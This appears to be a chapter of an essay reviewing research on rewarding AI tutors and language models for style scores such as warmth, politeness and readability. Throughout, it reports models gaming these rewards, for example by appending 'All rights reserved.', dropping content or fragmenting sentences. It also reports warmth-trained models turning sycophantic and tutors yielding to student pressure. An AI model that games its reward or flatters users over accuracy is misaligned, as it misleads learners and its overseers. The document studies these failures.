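Comparing replies to the same mistake controls for differences between mistakes but not for differences between tutors. One part of the competition asked programs to identify which of nine tutors had written an anonymous reply, and the best program scored 97 out of 100 on F1, a measure of accuracy. If a program can recognise a tutor from a single reply, a style feature partly reflects who wrote it.

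This matters because tutors differ in many ways at once. Annotators judged 45% of Phi-3's replies encouraging, compared with 16% of those from the larger Llama model, which was a far better tutor. Comparing these two would link encouragement with poor teaching, even if adding a kind word to a reply made no difference. The regression does not rule this out, because it does not compare each tutor's politer replies with the same tutor's less polite ones.

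Some of the classifiers are also weak. In the hand-labelling check, the politeness classifier ranked replies correctly about 74% of the time, but the classifier for pressing for accuracy did so only 61% of the time, not far above guessing. Yet that classifier did well on classroom transcripts, with an F1 of 0.84 out of 1.

A difference in definitions may explain the gap. *Using Transformers to Provide Teachers with Personalized Feedback on their Classroom Discourse* (Suresh, Jacobs and colleagues, 2021) describes the TalkMoves scheme, in which pressing for accuracy means prompting students to make a mathematical contribution or use mathematical language. Its example, "Can you give an example of an ordered pair?", does not challenge a wrong answer. In the tutoring study, the highest-scoring reply asks what to do first to find the difference between two types of baked goods, and the lowest-scoring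 reply was "Your answer is incorrect." The classifier seems to detect mathematical questions, whether or not they make the student reconsider anything. A reply that ends in a question usually makes the next step clear, so part of the +0.586 may just reflect overlap between this feature and the actionability item.

The coefficients for instructional moves also changed a lot between versions of the paper. In an earlier version, which left pressing for reasoning out of the regression, restating had a coefficient of 0.775 and pressing for accuracy only 0.174. In the latest version, pressing for accuracy has a larger coefficient than restating. The coefficients for lexical diversity, politeness and agentic language hardly changed. We can be fairly confident that instructional moves are associated with higher scores in this dataset, but we can't be confident about which move matters most.

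The quality score is itself a proxy, and good teaching can score poorly on it. Petukhova and Kochmar (2026), in *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation*, describe a pupil who answered 99 for 6 times 9 + 2. One reply explained that multiplication comes before addition and wrote out the steps. Another said, "Great try! What was your first step?" On the 8-point scale, the explanation gets 8 and the question gets 5, because it only partly identifies the mistake and does not locate it. Annotators still preferred the question because it guided the pupil towards finding the mistake.

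That question, a human reply, is also Abdulsalam and Aroyehun's top example of agentic language. The large negative coefficient for agentic language may therefore arise partly because tutors score higher for pointing out the mistake than for letting the pupil look for it. This is only one example, and the annotations are generally informative. Petukhova and Kochmar built a weighted score from eight of them, including these four, and when two replies differed clearly on it, their annotators agreed with the ranking 88% of the time.

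None of the students in the study took a test, and in about three quarters of the dialogues the student was a language model rather than a person who could have learned from the replies. Finding out whether politeness affects learning requires experiments that vary a tutor's politeness and then test real students.

Instructional moves have some support from real classrooms. In *The NCTE Transcripts*, Demszky and Hill (2022) analysed 1,660 elementary mathematics lessons by 317 teachers and found that discourse moves of this kind correlated with better observation scores and better learning outcomes. This is also a correlation, and teachers who use these moves may be better in other ways.

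### From correlation to target

Lexical diversity has the largest positive coefficient in the table, at +0.649 per standard deviation. Taking this literally would be absurd, because it would mean that a tutor could climb almost the entire 8-point scale just by raising its lexical diversity by twelve standard deviations. The reasons it is absurd apply to any correlation that someone wants to use as a training target.

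Varied vocabulary probably accompanies good teaching without causing it. A tutor who says which step went wrong and suggests how to check it needs a wider range of words than one who says "try again". The regression controls for length and the three instructional moves but not for how specific the reply is, so the estimated effect of lexical diversity can include the effect of specific content. If a developer rewards varied vocabulary, the tutor can meet the target with words that aren't about the pupil's mistake, which is an example of the causal variant of Goodhart's law.

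Another reason is that training would favour the easiest way to raise the score, which for a short reply is to avoid repeating words. Removing one of two repetitions from a 20-word reply doubles its score. A clear reply to the pupil who answered 34 to 43 − 17 might mention the "ones column" twice. A tutor trained to increase lexical diversity could write "ones column" first and then "units" or "right-hand digits", and the pupil would have to work out that these mean the same thing. Human tutors and models without this training have no reason to write like this, so the 2,444 replies contain little evidence about what happens when a tutor does.

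Acting on the negative coefficients would be no safer. A developer might penalise agentic language because its coefficient is −0.693. The study's example of the least agentic reply is "Sorry, you have messed up", and its most agentic is "Great job on your progress; let's tackle the next challenge together!" Neither contains any mathematics, so pushing the measure to either extreme would produce a bad tutor.

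Instructional moves are better targets because they are closer to teaching, but a tutor can also make them without helping the student learn. The study's top example of restating by a language model is "Actually, the correct product of 7 multiplied by 60 is 420, not 520." This repeats the student's answer but also gives away the correct one. A tutor rewarded for restating could learn to do this every time.

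Petukhova, Nguyen and Kochmar (2026), in *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation*, used the same four questions to test tutors that developers had trained. One of them, SocraticLM, had learned from a large set of dialogues to guide students by asking questions. A small automatic rater judged that 92% of its factually correct replies were fully actionable, but that only 5% clearly identified the student's mistake. SocraticLM often asked general questions about the task, which give the student something to do but have little to do with what went wrong. In ordinary replies, asking a question is associated with good teaching partly because tutors usually ask about the mistake, but SocraticLM had learned to ask questions without connecting them to the mistake.

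Petukhova and colleagues also trained their own tutors. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, on tutoring replies, then trained it further on pairs of replies to prefer the better one. The worse reply in each pair had a deliberate flaw, such as missing the mistake or revealing the answer. After this second stage, the share of the model's replies that were factually correct fell from 84.4% to 66.7%. Every pair dealt with a student's wrong answer, and most of the decline came when the student was right, where the share fell from 92.5% to 63.2%.

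The small rater's scores did not reflect this decline, because the researchers removed factually wrong replies before using it. It never answered "no" to any of the four questions for the remaining replies, and it ranked this tutor above all the others. GPT-5, judging the same replies, rated the tutor lower on all four questions than before the second stage, and the share it rated fully actionable fell from 80% to 38%. It is unclear which rater is more reliable. On a small set of replies from other models, the small rater agreed with human preferences somewhat better than GPT-5 did. But a developer who relied only on the small rater's scores would have chosen a tutor that makes factual errors in a third of its replies.

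## Training models to sound warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five language models to write more warmly. The warmer versions made more factual errors and were more prone to sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy. This is direct evidence of what warmth training does, unlike a correlation between politeness and lower teaching scores. The models were general assistants and no students took part, but a tutor that hesitates to contradict people will struggle to correct a pupil's mistake.

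### The warmth experiment

The training data came from ShareGPT, a public collection of about 100,000 ChatGPT conversations that users chose to share. Ibrahim and colleagues sampled 1,617 conversations, containing 3,667 replies, equally from six kinds of request, such as factual questions, technical help and advice. GPT-4o then rewrote each reply in a warmer style, with more empathy, inclusive pronouns such as "we", informal language and validation of the user's feelings. The researchers instructed it to preserve the exact meaning and factual accuracy, and checked 50 of the rewrites against the originals. If the rewriting worked as intended, only the style of the training examples changed.

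The researchers fine-tuned five models on the warm replies: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-4o. Warmth rose steeply during the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so they compared each original model with its version after two passes.

Their measure of warmth, SocioT Warmth, uses GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. It compares how probable a text is after a phrase like "My friend said" with how probable it is after one like "The stranger said". The warm phrases mention a friend, lover, mentor or idol, and the cold ones a stranger, enemy, examiner or dictator. The score is

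log P(text | warm phrase) − log P(text | cold phrase).

Examiners have to tell people when their answers are wrong, so plain marking of a pupil's work could well score as cold. The researchers used the score only to track training and never rewarded a model for it. Human raters also judged the trained models' replies to be warmer.

The models then answered 500 questions each from TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MedQA (medical exam questions, reworded as if a user were asking about a relative). They also answered 125 prompts about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. All answers were in free text, and GPT-4o marked them.

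The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, depending on the task. Training them to sound warm raised error rates by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The average increase, controlling for model and task, was 7.43 points. The increases of 10 to 30 points in the paper's abstract must come from particular models and conditions, since none of the four task averages reaches 10.

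Ibrahim and colleagues also added sentences to the questions. Some stated a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." Every model did worse on these, but the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. The gap was about 7 points when the user stated no belief, so roughly 4 of the 11 points come from the warm models' greater tendency to go along with the user.

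The gap between warm and original models was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. Anger and happiness did not change the gap significantly, and it narrowed to 5.24 points when the user expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it. The gap was 12.1 points when a message contained both an emotion and a false belief, much like a message from a discouraged pupil who has just given a wrong answer.

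Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a change of style affects factual accuracy because the models learned a connection between the two from human writing. People who want to seem warm often soften hard truths or avoid contradicting each other, so warm wording and accommodating behaviour tend to occur in the same texts. Training that increases one may then increase the other, even if every training example is accurate. The experiment did not test this explanation directly.

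### What the controls rule out

To check whether the warm models had become worse in general, the researchers tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. The warm models scored about as well as the originals, except that the smallest Llama lost 8.6 points on MMLU. A general loss of knowledge or reasoning is therefore unlikely to explain the other four models' behaviour. A developer who tested a warm maths tutor only on GSM8K would have seen nothing wrong.

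Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety training, but this probably did not cause the extra errors. The warm and original models refused at similar rates on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests.

Reply length explains very little of the increase in errors. The warm models wrote shorter replies, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, and shorter replies contained slightly more errors. Errors rose by about 0.32 points for every 100 fewer characters, so the 143-character difference accounts for less than half a point. With length held constant, warm training still raised errors by 6.99 points.

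In the most informative control, the researchers had the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral) and trained Qwen, the larger Llama and GPT-4o on them. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the original models'. They were consistently lower than the warm models' rates, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the conditions. If fine-tuning on these conversations were harmful in itself, the cold models should have got worse too. The comparison is weaker for GPT-4o, because its cold training was unstable and the researchers had to use a lower learning rate, which makes smaller changes to the model. They did not try cold training on the two smallest models.

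Finally, they instructed the models to be warm instead of fine-tuning them. Errors still rose in many conditions, by up to 14 points for Qwen when the user stated a false belief, so the problem is not limited to fine-tuning. However, the effect was generally smaller and less consistent.

### A missing control

The cold replies were also rewrites, so the experiment still lacked a control trained on unaltered replies. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) added one in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* by training on the original ShareGPT replies. They used a larger sample of 15,870 conversations and three models with about 8 billion parameters each. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on three of the tests from the warmth experiment.

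| Model and training replies | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, original tone | −9 | −2 | −2 |
| Llama 3.1, warm | −9 | −6 | −3 |
| Qwen3, original tone | −9 | −5 | −3 |
| Qwen3, warm | −6 | −9 | −4 |
| DeepSeek-R1, original tone | −3 | −14 | −10 |
| DeepSeek-R1, warm | −2 | −5 | −9 |

Accuracy fell by an average of 6.3 points with the original tone and 5.9 with the warm one. Shi and colleagues attribute most of the drop to a mismatch between ShareGPT's long, casual conversations and the short factual questions in the tests. Warmth may still have done some harm, since Llama and Qwen each lost 4 more points on TriviaQA with the warm replies than with the original ones.

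This seriously weakens the case that warmth caused the errors in small models. It weakens the case less for larger models, because cold training in the earlier experiment did no harm to models with at least 32 billion parameters. Shi and colleagues also used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA, while the warmth experiment collected free-text answers, and its warm models had mostly done fine on multiple-choice questions. Training a large model on the unaltered replies would be the most direct way to settle the disagreement, but neither team did this.

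Shi and colleagues also trained models to be warm without much loss of accuracy. They built 4,803 examples from the training portions of datasets that matched or resembled their tests, and had GPT-4o write warm answers. After training on these, Llama's scores on the three tests did not change, and the other two models' scores changed by at most 3 points. Training on questions similar to the tests probably helped preserve accuracy.

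Training on warm answers made the models less honest under pressure. On MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when a prompt pushes it to, Llama's score fell from 0.50 to 0.27, Qwen's from 0.31 to 0.22 and DeepSeek's from 0.68 to 0.55. A second version of the training set varied the tone by subject, with direct answers for maths, firm ones for prompts that invite sycophancy and warm ones for emotional support. All three models scored higher on MASK when trained on this version than on the uniformly warm one. The firm answers may explain the higher scores, since they gave the models practice in disagreeing.

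The same team also used reinforcement learning to reward a 7-billion-parameter model mainly for empathy. Its empathy rose while its factual recall and honesty fell. The team ran this experiment only once, on one model, but it is closer than the fine-tuning experiments to how a developer would use a warmth score.

Their criticism of SocioT Warmth draws on human ratings of empathy. People rated pairs of replies to the same question, and the metric agreed with them about which reply was more empathetic only 31% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. GPT-4o, used as a judge, agreed 78% of the time. Empathy differs from warmth, and human ratings in the original experiment confirm that its models did become warmer. But a developer who rewarded this metric in the hope of an empathetic tutor could get one that people find less empathetic.

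All five models in the original experiment date from 2024. Shi and colleagues retrained the smallest of them, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and added two newer models of about the same size. Current tutors may run on models that handle the conflict between warmth and accuracy better or worse than these do.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a related problem with ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. It finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

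OpenAI trains its models with reinforcement learning on a combination of reward signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with other changes. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them, so a model trained on their approval can learn to agree. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that in this update the company "focused too much on short-term feedback".

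The update did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations and in an A/B test with a small group of users. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust the users' response.

The A/B test was badly suited to catching this problem. OpenAI's A/B tests rely on measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback and which of two replies users prefer. The new reward also came from thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, so the test partly measured whether the model had become better at what training had just rewarded. If a school trained a tutor on pupils' ratings and then used pupils' ratings to evaluate it, the evaluation would have the same weakness.

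OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update combined several changes, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the feedback signal contributed. The case also concerns user approval rather than warmth. But it shows that a major developer can optimise a measure of what users like, see good results on its usual metrics and release a worse model. Afterwards, the company added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch.

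### Sycophancy as a safety risk in tutoring

*Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026), a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that AI tutors need similar checks before schools use them. Students often have to confront a misconception before they can replace it, which requires what the paper calls corrective friction. Training on human preferences discourages this friction, because people tend to prefer smooth, agreeable conversations. Students also trust a tutor and usually can't check its answers. Someone who knows a subject well may notice when a chatbot wrongly agrees with them, but a pupil learning subtraction may become more confident in the wrong method.

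They define the failure narrowly. A tutor commits it by validating or substantially blurring a misconception after the student has pressed it to agree. The pupil who got 34 for 43 − 17, for example, could apply pressure in any of three ways:

- by citing an authority: "My notes say you always take the smaller digit from the larger."
- by appealing to the tutor's kindness: "Please don't tell me I'm wrong again."
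- by using advanced language out of context: "I'm treating the digits as separate components, so only the distance between them matters."

To test for this, Kasneci and Kasneci built EduFrameTrap, a set of 360 misconceptions in mathematics, physics, economics, chemistry, biology and computer science. Each becomes nine short dialogues, one for every combination of the three kinds of pressure and three levels of student confidence. The student states the misconception, the tutor replies, the student applies pressure, and the tutor replies again. Two language models judge the last reply, and the researchers decide the cases where the models disagree.

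In tests as tutors, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave in 14.1% of the time across 4,529 replies. Both models are newer than those in the warmth experiment. Their overall rates were almost the same, but they had different weaknesses.

| Kind of pressure | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Notes or a teacher | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Appeal to kindness | 18.1% | 8.9% |
| Advanced language out of context | 7.7% | 17.9% |

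The student's confidence made little difference to GPT-5.2. Claude gave in most often, 27% of the time, when the student used advanced language but sounded unsure.

Automatic judging worked poorly. As a judge, GPT-5.2 flagged none of its own replies as sycophantic, although 322 of them were, according to the final labels. It also missed most of Claude's sycophantic replies. Claude flagged far more, and in 520 of the 530 disagreements the researchers decided that the tutor had given in. They checked 98 replies that both judges had passed and overturned 10. If that proportion held for all such replies, the true rate of sycophancy would be above 20%. Using GPT-5.2's verdicts as a training reward would therefore have rewarded tutors for politely giving in.

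The study did not score the tutors' first replies, so these figures have no baseline for how often the tutors would have accepted the misconception without pressure. The researchers settled nearly all the difficult cases themselves, and an independent panel might have been more lenient. The dialogues are artificial and no student took a test, so the harm to learning is an inference.

Kasneci and Kasneci accept that a tutor going along with a teacher's notation is following the course, and that blunt correction discourages some students and can lower their performance. Their definition therefore excludes replies that are merely warm, cautious or deferential. They also discuss the objection that the behaviour they define is an ordinary quality flaw, not a safety problem. The label matters in practice, because when OpenAI reviewed the GPT-4o update, it could stop a release for a safety failure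 but not for an unpleasant change in personality.

### Does politeness help or hinder tutoring?

Human tutors also avoid telling students that they are wrong. *Pragmatics and Pedagogy* (Person, Kreuz and colleagues, 1995) explains this with politeness theory, which the linguists Brown and Levinson developed by studying three languages. According to the theory, people try to protect their own and each other's self-image, or "face". Criticisms, requests and demands threaten face, especially when the two people are not close, when one has power over the other, or when the act is a large imposition. Speakers reduce the threat by looking for something to agree with, playing down what they ask for, or hinting so vaguely that the listener can ignore the hint. A tutor usually has power over the student and often does not know them well, so even a small correction can feel threatening.

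Person and colleagues looked for these habits in transcripts of graduate students tutoring undergraduates in research methods and of high school students tutoring seventh graders in algebra. One undergraduate wrongly defined an inferential statistic as information about something that is going to happen. The tutor went on to another point, beginning with "Also", and the student could easily have concluded that the answer was right. An algebra pupil showed a tutor a method that did not work. The tutor replied "Right", called it one way to do the problem, and said most people preferred the standard method.

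Politeness also hid gaps in understanding. One pupil twice told the tutor that word problems were no trouble. A more courteous tutor would have accepted that answer, but this one set a problem anyway, and the pupil then admitted, "I can't write the equations."

The paper's title says that politeness "may" inhibit tutoring, and the evidence supports no more than that. The researchers chose examples to illustrate a theory. They did not count how often such episodes happened or test what the students learned, and they noted that politeness can also put students at ease. They advised agreeing on ground rules before a session, so that the student expects to hear "No, your answer is wrong" and finds it less threatening.

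Experiments with software tutors suggest that politeness helps at least some learners. Wang and colleagues reported in *The politeness effect* (2008) that students learned more from a polite version of a tutoring program. The advantage was larger for students who preferred indirect feedback, had less experience with computers or lacked a background in engineering. Wang and Johnson also found, in *The Politeness Effect in an Intelligent Foreign Language Tutoring System* (2008), that polite feedback can influence motivation and learning.

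*Polite web-based intelligent tutors*, a later classroom study, compared hints such as "Let's convert the units of the first item" with "Convert the units of the first item now". The 132 high school students did equally well with either version, both immediately and on a delayed test. Contrary to an earlier laboratory study, politeness did not help students who scored low on a questionnaire about their prior knowledge. It did help those who made the most errors while using the tutor. That result could be chance, since it comes from one subgroup in a study with no overall effect, but it fits the earlier finding that politeness helps people who are less familiar with the material.

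The two lines of research are compatible because they concern different uses of politeness. Both hints about units give the student the exact next step, and the polite one only sounds friendlier. The human tutors could say whatever they liked, and they were sometimes polite instead of correcting the student. The regression on replies to maths errors fits this explanation, since politer replies did worse only at making the next step clear.

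A politeness score can rise whether the tutor's polite wording accompanies a clear correction or makes the correction vague. The students who seem to gain most from a friendly tone are probably also the least able to notice that a vague reply was meant as a correction.

An experiment could separate the effects of courtesy and vagueness by giving students one of four scripted tutors, either courteous or blunt, and either explicit or vague about the mistake. If vagueness causes the harm, students should learn less from both vague tutors. If courtesy helps beginners, they should learn most from the tutor that is both courteous and explicit. Results from scripted tutors would not predict what training does, so a fifth group should work with a tutor trained on a politeness score and free to choose its own words.

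## Rewarding readability scores

Several teams have rewarded models for their readability scores. These experiments give more direct evidence than the warmth experiment of what happens when training optimises a measure of style, because no model was rewarded for its warmth score in that experiment. A readability formula estimates how hard a text is to read from counts of its letters, syllables, words and sentences.

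### What the formulas count

Three formulas appear throughout this research:

- Flesch Reading Ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)
- Flesch–Kincaid grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59
- Automated Readability Index (ARI) = 0.5 × (words per sentence) + 4.71 × (characters per word) − 21.43

A higher Flesch Reading Ease score means an easier text. A text scoring 90 suits an eleven-year-old, and one scoring 30 suits a college student. The other two formulas estimate the American school grade a reader needs to understand a text, so a lower score means easier reading.

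All three formulas use only sentence length and word length, so shuffling the words within every sentence would leave the scores unchanged. Armbruster, Osborn and Davison (1985), in *Readability Formulas May Be Dangerous to Your Textbooks*, point out that such formulas ignore how familiar the content is, how the writer has organised it and how motivated the reader is. They also put one passage from a sixth-grade science textbook through four popular formulas and got grade levels ranging from 3.1 to 7.

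A small edit shows what the formulas miss. Suppose a tutor tells a pupil, "The fractions have different denominators, so you cannot add the numerators yet." This is one sentence with 12 words and 23 syllables, so its Flesch–Kincaid grade is

0.39 × 12 + 11.8 × (23 ÷ 12) − 15.59 = 11.71.

Replacing "so" with a full stop gives two sentences with 11 words and 22 syllables between them:

0.39 × 5.5 + 11.8 × 2 − 15.59 = 10.16.

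The reading grade level drops by about 1.5, but the tutor no longer says that the first fact is the reason for the second. A pupil who already understands common denominators will infer the connection, but one who needed the explanation may not.

ARI falls even more, from 10.9 to 9.2. Flesch Reading Ease gets slightly worse, from 32.5 to 32.1, because removing a short word raises the average number of syllables per word. The edit therefore improves the score on one formula and worsens it on another that uses the same two averages.

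The formulas give a better score for splitting the sentence, not for removing the reason. If the second sentence began with "So", the Flesch–Kincaid grade would be 9.4, the lowest of the three versions. But this doesn't work with every connective. "Because the fractions have different denominators" is not a complete sentence, so a writer who splits a "because" sentence has to rephrase it or drop the word.

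### Textbooks written to a formula

American textbook publishers faced this incentive decades before language models did. Armbruster and colleagues report that some states would consider a textbook series only if it came with specified reading levels. Publishers could reach any level by shortening sentences and choosing easier words.

Davison and Kantor (1982) had already warned against this. They compared four texts written mainly for adults with versions adapted for less skilled readers. Some of the changes, such as splitting complex sentences and swapping vocabulary, made the text harder to understand. The best adaptations came from people who wrote conscientiously instead of trying to hit a score. Davison and Kantor based these conclusions on analysing the texts and called for experiments to find out what makes a text readable.

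Armbruster and colleagues illustrate the problem with two explanations of why the pores in a leaf close at night. The version that fits the readability formula begins, "The light fades in the evening. Photosynthesis becomes slower," and continues as a list of events with almost nothing to connect them. The other version begins with "Because the light fades" and links the steps with "thus" and "consequently". It also explains that respiration keeps producing carbon dioxide in the dark, which the first version leaves out. Pupils would probably learn more from the second version, but some of the gain would come from this extra step rather than the connectives.

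Easier words can cause trouble too. UXmatters' *Readability Formulas* (2019) describes a test of a revised lease with low-income tenants who had trouble reading. The writers had changed the heading "Security Deposit" to "Promise Money", which has fewer syllables and more common words, and scored better on every formula. Most of their changes worked well, but this one did not.

A readability formula can still be useful for comparing existing books, since writers often use longer words and sentences for harder ideas. Shortening the sentences afterwards improves the score without making the ideas easier, which is an example of the causal variant of Goodhart's law. Even the comparisons may be poor, as NC State's *Study Shows ‘Readability’ Scores Are Largely Inaccurate* reports that the formulas offer little insight into which age groups can read and understand a text.

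### Training a model on ARI

Wang, Sterman and colleagues (2024), in *Science Out of Its Ivory Tower*, trained a small language model, Gemma-2B, to rewrite scientific abstracts for people without a college degree. They started with a version trained on 3,030 *PNAS* abstracts, each paired with a statement of the paper's significance for a wider audience. Those statements were only slightly easier to read than the abstracts, with an average ARI of 18.1 compared with 18.9. Imitating them could simplify the text only a little, so the researchers turned to reinforcement learning.

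In pilot runs that used the Automated Readability Index (ARI) as the only reward, the model often reduced an abstract to a very short summary, sometimes a single sentence. ARI doesn't measure how much of the original content is kept, so the model wasn't penalised for leaving most of it out.

The researchers then tried a reward with two separate parts: sentence length and how common the words are in English Wikipedia, measured as the natural logarithm of a word's frequency per billion words. "Big" scores 11.8 on this scale and "colossal" 7.3. The table compares the fine-tuned model with the best ARI-trained model they obtained and with the split-reward model that reached the lowest grade. "Basic words" are those on a list of about 1,500 for learners of English.

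| Training | ARI | Words per sentence | Word frequency (log) | Basic words per 100 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 15.5 | 20.6 | 11.9 | 77 |
| ARI reward | 12.6 | 16.4 | 12.0 | 84 |
| Split reward | 12.5 | 17.7 | 12.4 | 99 |

The two rewards produced almost the same ARI in different ways. The ARI-trained model cut 4.2 words from the average sentence, which by the formula accounts for 2.1 of its 2.9-grade improvement. Its words became a little shorter but not significantly more common, so much of the jargon remained. The split-reward model got about half its improvement from shorter sentences, and its words were about 1.6 times as common as the fine-tuned model's. ARI alone gives no reason to prefer the split-reward model.

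Training was very sensitive to the weights in the split reward. The successful runs used a weight of 4 for word frequency and at most 0.2 for sentence length. When the researchers raised the sentence-length weight to 0.5, the value ARI uses, training collapsed within a few hundred steps.

### Why the researchers stopped early

As training went on, the split-reward models began to end their summaries with irrelevant phrases such as "(show more)" and "All rights reserved." The same thing often happened in runs that used ARI. These endings add very short sentences, which lower the average sentence length. Suppose a summary has 120 words in six sentences and averages 5.2 characters per word, giving an ARI of 13.1. Adding "All rights reserved." reduces the average sentence from 20 words to 17.6 and lowers the ARI to 11.9, a drop of more than one grade, even though the rest of the summary is no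 simpler.

A KL penalty applied throughout did not prevent this. A short ending leaves the rest of the summary unchanged, so it probably adds little to the penalty compared with how much it raises the reward.

Wang and colleagues watched for the breakdown on abstracts kept out of training. The grade level would settle for a while, then start falling rapidly again. At about the same time, word frequency would begin to vary much more between sentences in a summary. They took this to mean that the score was improving at the expense of good language and relevant content, and they reported results for the copy of the model saved just before this happened.

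The grades of 12.6 and 12.5 therefore reflect where the researchers chose to stop training, and would have been lower if it had continued. A developer who kept the copy with the best readability score would have chosen a worse model. The researchers also tried penalising the unevenness in word frequency in the reward, but this had limited success, and the measure was more useful as a warning to people than as a training signal.

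Three members of the team checked ten summaries from each model and found no invented facts, though the ARI-trained model often left its summaries unfinished. If one in ten of a model's summaries contained an invented fact, a check of this size would still miss the problem about 35% of the time. Some losses of meaning were also hard to judge. One abstract stated that zinc inhibits the *outward* movement of part of a cell channel, while the simplified version said only that it stops the channel's parts from moving. No outside readers took a comprehension test, so the experiment shows how the text changed but not whether anyone understood it better.

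### Combining rewards and setting a target

If a developer adds several rewards together, a model can make up for a very low score on one with a high score on another. A rewrite that scores 1 for simplicity and 0.1 for preserving content averages 0.55, but multiplying the two scores gives 0.1. In *Keep it Simple*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) therefore multiplied the scores for simplicity, fluency and preserved content.

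Other versions of the model were trained with one reward missing. Without the fluency reward, the model learned to raise its simplicity score by adding punctuation, which produced fragments such as "NASA's Curiosity rover. celebrated. A major milestone". Without the content reward, it raised the score by removing facts, and its version of a story about a rover on Mars no longer named the planet.

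Two guardrails set the whole reward to zero. One applies if a rewrite is less than 0.6 or more than 1.5 times the original's length, a limit that would have blocked the one-sentence abstracts. The other applies if a rewrite introduces a new name, such as that of a person or place, because these were usually errors. The researchers also trained a second program alongside the model to distinguish its paragraphs from real ones, since a model can learn to exploit a fixed measure of fluency.

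This design is much stronger than ARI alone, but the edit to the fractions sentence would probably still pass. The content score comes from another model that tries to fill in words missing from the original, using the rewrite as a guide. The blanks exclude very common words, which normally include "so" and "because", so deleting a connective lowers the score little or not at all. The edited text is also fluent and almost as long as the original, and it adds no new names.

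Laban and colleagues tested their simplified news stories on readers, who completed a comprehension task 18% faster on average with no loss of accuracy. Readers had to try again after a wrong answer, so any confusion would have partly shown up as a longer completion time.

Their simplicity reward also aimed for a specific drop in grade level instead of the lowest possible grade. They based the target on news stories that educators had rewritten for different grades. A paragraph at grade 10 should drop by 3.1 grades, while one at grade 5 should drop by only 0.6 because it is already fairly simple.

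*Generating Summaries with Controllable Readability Levels* (Ribeiro, Bansal and Dreyer, 2023) describes a model that summarises news articles at a readability level the user requests. The model's reward depended on how closely the summary's Flesch Reading Ease score matched the request. It was 1 for an exact match, about 0.61 for a miss of 10 points in either direction and about 0.14 for a miss of 20. The model therefore gained no reward by making a summary simpler than the user wanted.

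People then compared the summaries in groups of three, choosing the most and least readable and the most and least informative. The researchers converted these choices into chess-style ratings, with every method starting at 25. The table compares the model before and after reinforcement learning.

| Requested score | Training | Score achieved | Readability rating | Informativeness rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
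| 90 | Examples only | 67.6 | 33.4 | 21.2 |
| 90 | With reward | 77.8 | 34.7 | 7.9 |
| 50 | Examples only | 48.4 | 22.8 | 31.9 |
| 50 | With reward | 53.5 | 29.5 | 23.7 |

At the easiest level, the reward raised the Flesch score by 10 points, but people's readability ratings rose by only 1.3 points, which is less than the ratings' uncertainty of about 2 points. Informativeness fell by more than 13 points. At the middle level, people found the summaries noticeably more readable and the loss of information was smaller, which might be a worthwhile exchange for some readers. A target score removes the incentive to simplify endlessly, but it does not protect the content if the target is extreme.

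### Readability rewards in 2025 and 2026

In *REPQA*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer patients' questions about health. They rewarded a Flesch–Kincaid grade close to 6 and a low share of medical terms, and penalised trivial answers. To measure accuracy, they had another language model use each reply to answer a multiple-choice question. That model should answer correctly only if the reply contained the important information.

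The method that improved readability most lowered the accuracy of both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on all four types of question, by roughly 1 to 10 percentage points. In one example, a reply about cholesterol drugs still named statins but merged several other classes of drug into one vague sentence. However, Qwen lost even more accuracy when the researchers asked it for plain language without training it. Simplification can therefore reduce accuracy even without reinforcement learning, and training with a reward can sometimes reduce it less than prompting does.

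The jargon penalty would be risky in a tutor. Replacing the technical term "denominator" with "bottom number" may help a pupil today but leave them unable to read the next exam question. Rahman, Irbaz and colleagues (2024) dealt with a similar problem in cancer education in *Health Text Simplification*. They left out a reward for common words so that their models would not lose rare but medically important words.

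Models can still hack the reward when a more elaborate measure replaces the formula. Ayguadé Domingo, Bott and Saggion (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for improving Large Language Models' Catalan text simplification capabilities*, used SARI, which compares the words a model adds, deletes and keeps with those in a human simplification. Before training, they noticed that their model often failed to stop writing. These overlong outputs tended to score higher than shortened versions because the extra text made them more likely to include words from the human version by chance.

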